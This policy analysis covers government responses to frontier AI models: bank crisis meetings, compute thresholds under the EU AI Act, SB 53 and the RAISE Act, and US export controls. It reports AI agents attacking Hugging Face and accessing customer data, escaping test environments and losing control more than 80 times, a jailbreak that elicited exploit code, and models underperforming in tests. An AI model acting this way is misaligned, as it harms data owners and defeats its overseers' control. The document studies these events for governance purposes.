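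Unlike Mythos, an AGI claim doesn't give a meeting an obvious subject, so a convener who started from the label would have no way to narrow the invitation list. With Astra, the "critical" cyber rating would have been a better guide, because it pointed to the operators of important networks.

Deciding whether to invite the developer is harder. Its staff know the model best, and only they can promise access or delay a wider release. The White House invited AI executives to a meeting in May 2023. But the developer may hope to sell the model to the other guests, and they may be reluctant to describe their weaknesses in front of it. News reports name nobody from Anthropic at the Treasury meeting, although the company had briefed officials separately. According to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), Anthropic later agreed to Bailey's request to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international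 body of financial authorities. It is probably best for the developer to present the evidence, answer questions and leave before the others discuss defences.

Officials have good reason to keep some details secret, since a list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers and a rumour that a particular bank is vulnerable could frighten its customers. The meeting itself is much harder to hide. The Treasury meeting stayed out of the news for two days, until Bloomberg reported it from anonymous sources before any official had described it publicly. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett later explained it on Fox News. In Canada, officials confirmed their meeting promptly, and the regulator said its purpose was to raise awareness and assess the situation. A convener loses little by announcing the date, guests and purpose in advance while keeping the technical details private.

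The convener also needs to know what the meeting should decide. When the evidence is a few hours old, only warning people is reasonable, since a binding order might force banks to spend money on the wrong repairs. But a warning alone leaves no way to check later whether it worked. Even on the first day, the meeting could settle which systems each bank will check first, who is responsible and when they will report back. It could also decide who will ask the developer for access on behalf of those without it.

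After the meeting, someone has to follow up. A finance minister can get chief executives to come at short notice but is unlikely to read their repair schedules. A supervisor has staff for that, but its reviews create more paperwork for the engineers who should be repairing systems. The ECB's supervisory teams will review each bank's plan, and the ECB will share common lessons. It tried to limit the paperwork by postponing its annual IT risk questionnaire from September to the following February, so that banks could concentrate on the urgent work.

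### Plans and exercises

Governments already have some crisis arrangements, though they designed most of them for emergencies in general. Britain's best-known one is COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, where ministers and officials coordinate the response to a major emergency. One department normally leads, and the others contribute their own information and powers. COBR has no legal powers of its own, so it relies on those the ministers present already have. Choosing a lead department would be awkward after an AGI announcement, because the science department has the AI Security Institute but the first damage might appear in banks or hospitals.

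Canada's resiliency group has a more specific plan. It runs regular crisis simulations, and its members can activate it to coordinate the financial sector's response to an incident that threatens the whole system. The Bank of Canada's *Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group* explains that the group can also hold "situational awareness" meetings without being in crisis mode, and the meeting of 10 April fits that description. Such meetings are useful for AI news because officials can gather early without declaring an emergency.

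In the United States, CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI in 2024. In a tabletop exercise, people who would handle a real emergency talk through an invented one while organisers feed them new information. Microsoft hosted the first in June. Scale AI hosted the second in September, a year and a half before the Treasury meeting, and it simulated an AI security incident in the financial sector. About 150 people from government, industry and foreign agencies contributed to the exercises. CISA used what it learned to write the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, which explains how companies can voluntarily share information about an incident and what the agency will do with it.

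The playbook mainly covers incidents in which someone attacks or compromises an AI system. Mythos was working as intended, but officials feared what people could do with it, and no incident had happened yet. A plan that starts with a report of damage is little help when a company announces a new ability.

Researchers have proposed plans for cases closer to an AGI announcement. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Wasil, Smith and colleagues, examines how well the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies: a powerful system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a model, and users getting past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The paper recommends that the government prepare responses in advance, as it does for terrorism and pandemics. These recommendations give officials no new duties or powers.

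In a role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies and make decisions over several simulated years as AI improves. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games and reports that races between players were destabilising, that cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that company and national interests were hard to reconcile. The findings rest on facilitators' observations of people who knew they were playing, so they are more useful for suggesting problems than for predicting what ministers would do. They also provide little evidence about the first day after an announcement.

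Since the Mythos release, officials have asked for more practice. At a Senate hearing on 21 April, Senator Pete Ricketts asked Kevin Warsh, the nominee to succeed Powell, how he would modernise the Federal Reserve's scenario-planning exercises. Warsh replied that the central bank needed to be "on the front end" of the technology, but gave no details in the exchange reported in FedScoop's *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models* (2026). Buch suggested that banks rehearse very fast attacks, attacks that exploit previously unknown flaws, and the loss of a cloud provider.

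### How such meetings go wrong

A meeting can bring in the wrong sectors or too few of them. Banks were a sensible choice in April, given the fear for payments, but the guest list was incomplete. None of the examples that Anthropic published involved a flaw specific to financial institutions. The closest was a browser attack that let a malicious website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. The browser's maker would have to repair that flaw, and several large software companies were already working with Mythos. Smaller banks had the best grounds for complaint, because they ran similar risks with fewer security staff and had to learn about the meeting from the news. Dimon later defended the limits on access, saying they were meant to control the damage from a wide release and not to keep small banks out, according to FStech's *Jamie Dimon likens Claude Mythos risks to giving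 civilians 'ballistic missiles'*.

A meeting can also take the place of action. The American record is mixed. Large banks were testing Mythos soon afterwards, but three weeks later the regulators were still gathering views and had announced no new requirement. This criticism is easier to make of Britain, where the industry group said it was prepared after a single meeting. Parliament's Treasury Committee had already criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under the supervision regime for critical suppliers before the end of 2026. *UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate* (Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo, 2026) reports that British regulators did not want to write rules for AI in finance while the technology was changing so fast. That is a fair argument against detailed rules about models, but a weaker one against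 supervising the companies every bank depends on.

The third danger is that news of the meeting spreads alarm. Bessent thought this had happened. On 13 April he called the reports "overdramatized" and said that he had not meant to sound the alarm. In the interview published as Semafor's *Bessent* (2026), he explained that the chief executives "happened to be in town", so it was convenient to bring them in and hear their thoughts. Hassett agreed that the bankers were in Washington anyway, but he also spoke of "a sense of urgency" and said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Bowman called such discussions "extremely beneficial".

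Convenience explains how the meeting could happen so quickly, but not why the country's two most senior financial officials wanted it on the day of the release. Bessent said in the same interview that cyberattacks had become more likely and more severe, and by 3 May he was describing a "step change" in the power of one model. His complaint about the coverage would be more convincing if the Treasury had published its own account of the meeting before the story leaked.

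There is little sign that the meeting caused a panic. Some of the alarm came earlier, as shares in cybersecurity companies had fallen in late March after details of Mythos leaked, according to MPA's *Powell, Bessent convene banks over AI concerns*. Six days after the meeting, Bessent still boasted that the stock market was above its late-February level. The news did draw the attention of officials elsewhere. Canada's group met the day after Bloomberg's story, and regulators in Britain and Asia followed within weeks. Some of them would have acted anyway, because Anthropic had publicly announced the model's abilities on the same day.

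## Legal duties that begin at a capability or compute threshold

The officials who called in the banks in April could order very little, because only a law can impose duties on an AI developer. No frontier-AI law in the European Union, California or New York attaches a duty to the word AGI, so announcing AGI does not change what a company must do under those laws. An American defence act of December 2025 does use the term. It required the Pentagon to set up a committee to study how such systems might develop, but a company's announcement has no effect under that act either.

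These laws rely on other triggers, which are facts that start a legal duty or permit an official action once established. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which duties apply. A capability threshold is a stated ability, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack unaided. An incident trigger is a harmful event that the developer must report.

### The European Union's presumption at 10^25

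The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. Because that is hard to measure, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies.

The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The EU uses compute to identify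 which models the Commission hears about first, but the underlying legal test is capability.

Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed sets deadlines. Under the code, a company has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

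The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. It can demand documents under Article 91. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, a month before GPT-6 Astra came out. An amendment that summer postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems.

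### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used the same threshold. Any company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the important duties apply only to large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

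SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it identifies and manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the role of outside testers.

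Even before releasing a model, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and may be the state's earliest official information about an unreleased model.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to be covered.

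### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act is weaker than the bill its legislature passed in June 2025. That bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, which they did in early 2026. The final version drops the ban, resembles SB 53 in most respects and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

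It differs from SB 53 mainly in its reporting deadline and oversight. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, will oversee them. Illinois has since become the third state with a frontier-AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

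| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Who has the main duties | Providers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| What they file or publish | Notification within two weeks; technical documents | Risk framework; report at release; summaries on internal use | Risk framework; report at release; disclosure statement |
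| Incident deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours |
| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new supervisory office |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The gap between the penalties grows with the developer's turnover. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined €900 million in the EU, but only $1 million for a single violation in California.

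### How to work out training compute

A standard estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two are used to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

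Consider a model with 2×10^11 (200 billion) active parameters, trained on 2×10^13 (20 trillion) tokens:

6 × (2×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 24×10^24 = 2.4×10^25 operations

This is more than twice the EU threshold but less than a quarter of the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. The developer would have to notify the Commission, but the model would not be a frontier model in either state. To pass 10^26 at the same size, the model would need about 8.3×10^13 training tokens, more than four times as many.

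The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. This model might have 2×10^12 parameters in total and use only a tenth of them for any one token. An outsider who put the total into the formula would get 2.4×10^26 and wrongly conclude that the model exceeded all three thresholds.

The formula covers only the main training run. Afterwards, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. SB 53 also counts the computing used for this, for fine-tuning and for other material changes to an earlier model, so a series of updates can together exceed the threshold. If the developer in the example released four successive updates, each using another 2×10^25 operations, the fourth would bring the total to 10.4×10^25 and be the first to qualify as a frontier model.

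### What each kind of trigger can miss

Compute measures how much calculation went into a model, not how well developers used it. A failed training run on poor data uses as many operations as a successful one. Small models can also learn from the answers of much larger ones, a method called distillation. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of such answers would need only 1.2×10^24 operations, well below every threshold, and might still acquire a dangerous skill. Under the AI Act's recitals, the compute used to generate synthetic training data should count towards the total, but SB 53 does not mention it.

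Training compute also leaves out everything that happens after training. Astra, for example, scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness and no extra training.

Capability thresholds are closer to what governments care about, but they depend on good tests. Tests can miss a dangerous model if testers overlook an ability or the model performs below its ability during testing. A harmless model can also be placed above the threshold because its training data included the test questions, or because its developer rated it highly as a precaution, as OpenAI did with Astra in biology.

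Nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists, so a law that depends on that measurement may leave officials only a few weeks to act before release. Under SB 53, the developer, not the state, sets the capability thresholds in its own framework.

Incidents are the most solid evidence, but they come late, and a narrow definition of "incident" can exclude serious ones. One example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

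SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report this. Theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Damage short of catastrophic risk does not count either, and the datasets were presumably worth far less than the $1 billion threshold. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but only outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour. The agents were in a test of hacking ability, and lawyers could dispute whether such a test is designed to elicit an escape.

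An incident trigger can also single out a model that is no more dangerous than its rivals, just because its developer's test environment was easier to escape.

### Powerful models below 10^26

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 operations. Some of these models set new performance records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) noted. Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in training methods. Laws with a threshold of 10^26 operations could therefore miss some record-setting models.

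*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a social media clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning does not close the gap. A commenter there pointed out that "most" allows exceptions, and that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, because one model over the threshold is enough. It must publish a framework and report on the risks of using its frontier models internally. But the duties to publish a risk report at release and to report incidents apply only to frontier models. For other models, SB 53 encourages reporting but does not require it. Anthropic could release a record-breaking Claude model trained with 9×10^25 operations without having to report on it under California law. The company publishes system cards anyway,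 but the law would not require a less forthcoming competitor to do the same.

The whistleblower rules protect safety staff at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic risk from any of its general-purpose models, even those below the compute threshold. For those models, an employee's warning may be the state's only source of information.

The EU is less exposed because its threshold is 10^25 operations, so a model just under 10^26 is still far above it, and the Commission can designate smaller models. But the same trend will eventually affect the EU threshold too. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 1.1×10^25 in 2027 and 3.7×10^24 in 2028, when it would fall below both thresholds.

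Radar Digital gives an example of capabilities improving without better pretraining. Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

### The case for compute as a first filter

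People who defend compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that regulators should use it as an initial filter to pick out models for closer inspection, and not as the sole basis for deciding what safeguards a model needs. Developers can calculate training compute at almost no cost before training starts, while there is still time to prepare. A compute threshold also spares the great majority of companies, which could never afford a training run large enough to reach it.

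The California Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and consider whether a company can tell in advance that it is covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria, but a capability test would have difficulty meeting any of them.

Compute can be hard to verify from outside. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high. A state that wants to check whether a model meets a legal compute threshold will need the developer's records.

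Supporters of the filter argument should also favour a low threshold with light initial duties and a power to add models that fall below it. Closer inspection will clear the harmless models that a first filter catches, but nobody will inspect the dangerous ones it misses. The EU has something close to this arrangement, while California and New York have a high threshold and no power to add models below it.

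The drawback of a low threshold is that the number of models above it keeps growing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, compared with 45 to 148 above 10^26. They also considered a moving threshold that captures every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a moving threshold has the same weakness that Kaplan's figures showed, because one company's enormous run could raise it above another company's more efficient and equally capable model.

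California's first review is due by 1 January 2027, four weeks after Kaplan's post. It can only produce recommendations, so changing the threshold will take another act of the legislature. Earlier drafts of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definitions directly, but the final version dropped that power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

### When a company's promises become binding

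Large AI companies published risk frameworks before any law required it, and could ignore or rewrite them at will. SB 53 requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A capability threshold that a company set for itself, such as OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity, can therefore become legally binding.

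GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the reasoning for this approach. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk practices and gives public bodies ways to check them. The approach also suits a fast-changing subject, because a company can revise a framework much faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

The drawback is that a company that makes specific promises exposes itself to more liability than one that makes vague promises. A promise to test every model for four named risks is easier to break, and easier to check, than a promise to take risk seriously. SB 53 limits this problem by listing ten subjects that every framework must cover, including capability thresholds and the use of outside testers, but it does not say how strict the thresholds must be. A company can also legally weaken its framework if it publishes the new version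 and its reasons within 30 days.

### GPT-6 Astra under the two laws

OpenAI has not published Astra's training compute, but it is very probably above both thresholds. If 100,000 processors, about the number Nvidia's chief executive mentioned, each did 10^15 useful operations per second, together they would pass 10^25 operations in about 28 hours and 10^26 in less than 12 days, though OpenAI may not have used all of them for one run. OpenAI has also published the framework that SB 53 requires, and when critics accused it of breaking that law over Astra, it did not reply that the model was too small to be covered.

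In the EU, OpenAI would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that Astra would exceed 10^25 operations, probably well before the launch. The duties to test the model, reduce its risks and report incidents apply to the version OpenAI offers in the Union. The Commission could then demand documents and, if they were inadequate, evaluate Astra under Article 92. As Constantin notes, it could not have required that evaluation before the release.

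Under California's SB 53, OpenAI deployed Astra when it offered the model to business customers on 3 September, and it had to publish its risk report by that day. Giving outside testers access did not count as deployment, because the law exempts access given mainly for evaluation. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information. The state could not delay the launch, whatever the card contained.

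A dispute soon arose over whether the card contained everything required. On 14 September, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. In May the company had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would give each model a risk tier from one to three in every category.

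OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. The models' system cards followed the older Preparedness Framework, which has different categories and, according to the Midas Project, no assessment for loss of control. That omission is the most serious part of the complaint because SB 53 names evading human control as a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment in July. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, stressing how little the law demanded.

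OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. This defense has some merit. Astra's card covers cyber and biological risks at length. It also describes tests of whether the model stays within its permissions and whether a monitor can follow its reasoning, which are clearly relevant to loss of control. A court might decide that the card covered the substance under other headings.

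The missing tiers are harder to explain. The four categories match those in the EU's code of practice, so OpenAI may have written one framework for both California and the EU and assigned the tiers in confidential reports to the AI Office. Those reports would show that it had done the assessments, but SB 53 requires a public summary of the results. On the facts reported, the Midas Project has a stronger argument than OpenAI about the tiers, but its claim that OpenAI failed to examine the risks at all is weaker.

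The possible penalties are small. One violation for each of the three releases would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. If every missing tier counted separately, the twelve violations would cost at most $12 million. Only the Attorney General can bring the case, not The Midas Project. OpenAI had denied a similar accusation in February over an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026).

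No penalty under SB 53 over Astra had become public by early December, but California had acted against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with a subpoena on 30 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

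The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. Neither law depends on how much compute was used to train a model or whether anyone died. The unfair-competition penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but the state is also asking for court orders that would make OpenAI change how it tests its models. SB 53's penalty clause, by contrast, provides only for fines.

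## Powers to delay, restrict or withdraw a model

Neither California nor the European Union could have delayed the launch of GPT-6 Astra under its frontier-AI law. A government that wants to slow or stop a model immediately has to use older laws, most of them written for weapons technology, personal data or misleading advertising. The US government did this in June 2026, and two of the world's strongest models went offline everywhere for 18 days.

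### From a request to an order

A government's mildest option is to ask the company to delay, restrict or withdraw the model. This needs no legal authority, and the company may refuse, although one that wants government contracts may not feel free to. Government testing of a model also usually depends on the developer's consent, but a bad result gives officials grounds for stronger action. An investigation is more forceful because investigators can usually demand documents and testimony, and go to court if the company refuses.

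Like any employer, a government can also quickly ban its own staff from using a model, but this protects only the government. Export controls reach further because they limit what a company can supply to foreigners. The most forceful step is to order a company to withdraw a model from all users, but few countries have a law that plainly allows this.

Even a ban on official use can exceed the government's legal powers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) concerns a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.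 The court called the government's supporting record "slim". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation and ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights.

### The June order

Trump had planned to sign an order on frontier models in May, at a ceremony with technology executives. The White House cancelled the signing hours beforehand, after calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the industry. Lawfare reported that one worry was that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a version that cut the government's early access to models from 90 days to 30.

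Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for unreleased models. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using classified tests of cyber ability. The decision does not depend on whether the company calls its model AGI or on the model's skill in biology.

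The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then its partners another 12, the public would wait six weeks.

The order did not create a licensing system, and section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. But section 5 leaves agencies with every power they already have under other laws, so an agency could still impose a licence requirement under an existing statute, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

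### How an export rule switched off two models

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

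Americans lost access because of how export law treats foreign nationals, though Lutnick had not ordered Anthropic to cut Americans off. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Citizens and permanent residents are exempt, so a company has to know a user's status before it answers a prompt. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and Anthropic could not check their nationality in real time, so the only safe way to obey was to switch both models off for everyone. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

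Commerce was able to act fast because it used an "is informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that the company now needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but that none had been this broad. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

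The government acted after hearing about a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to find software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government published no evidence to the contrary. Kessler said only that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The government had already seen the model, since American and British testers had examined its safeguards before the launch.

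Public fear played little visible part in this. Reports describe a warning from one company, and Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman write that officials were concerned military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models.

Commerce relaxed the restriction in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that safeguards were in place to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak in more than 99% of attempts. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if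 circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick gave no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

### Whether the letter was lawful

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a separate regulation, allows Commerce to require a licence if an item poses an unacceptable risk of going to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support for the second ground, but the firm knows of no precedent for using it against every foreigner in every country.

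It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but not the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress has been considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers think it lacks that power.

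The department's best reply is probably that access can gradually transfer the technology, because a foreign laboratory can use a model's answers for distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* weakens this reply with a parallel from ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs, even though programmers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code. The essay credits the law professor Alan Rozenshtein with another theory, that a single answer could be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a controlled item. That theory would cover a working recipe for a weapon, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

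According to Gizmodo, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". (An API is the connection through which other software uses a model.) If he was right, Anthropic could lawfully have left both models running. But it was unlikely to test that reading after being threatened with criminal penalties on a Friday evening.

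A challenger would also have some difficulty in court. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the ordinary judicial review of agency action, so a company has to argue that Commerce went beyond the statute altogether or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's powers and that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which one of the emergency statutes protects from control.

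In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process for controlling an emerging technology, whether other models had the same ability, and who could decide to restore access. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which removed most of the reason for a judge to rule on them. The next company to receive such a letter may therefore face the same uncertainty.

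### Licensing in practice

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the request of two White House offices, offering the model on 26 June to about 20 companies instead of the public. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* quotes the company as writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default". By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch.

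In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner had already made the case at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the executive branch set the standards a model must meet, choose who gets it early and decide when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president could use the same secret process to favour a political ally or a company in which his family has invested.

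The worry extends beyond the administration's opponents on the left. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order an involuntary licensing system in practice.

The administration says that the framework is voluntary, as section 3(c) implies, and that the government assesses the risks of each model independently. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But when a congressman asked what would make the next laboratory come forward, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". This reply is the best evidence for Conner's view, because citing such tools is a strange way to defend a voluntary scheme.

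Astra is harder to classify. Brockman said the government had reviewed it and requested no changes. That could mean that officials intervene little, or that OpenAI had already made the changes it expected them to want, such as blocking the most advanced cyber abilities.

The framework might settle the question, but the White House has kept it secret since finishing it around 1 August. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for it on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found were exempt from disclosure (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*). The government's index lists the framework as a seven-page document. Another 28 records are messages telling AI laboratories which partners had clearance for early access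 to a model. The last is dated 17 September, two weeks after Astra's launch, so the approval of individual customers did not end with GPT-5.6.

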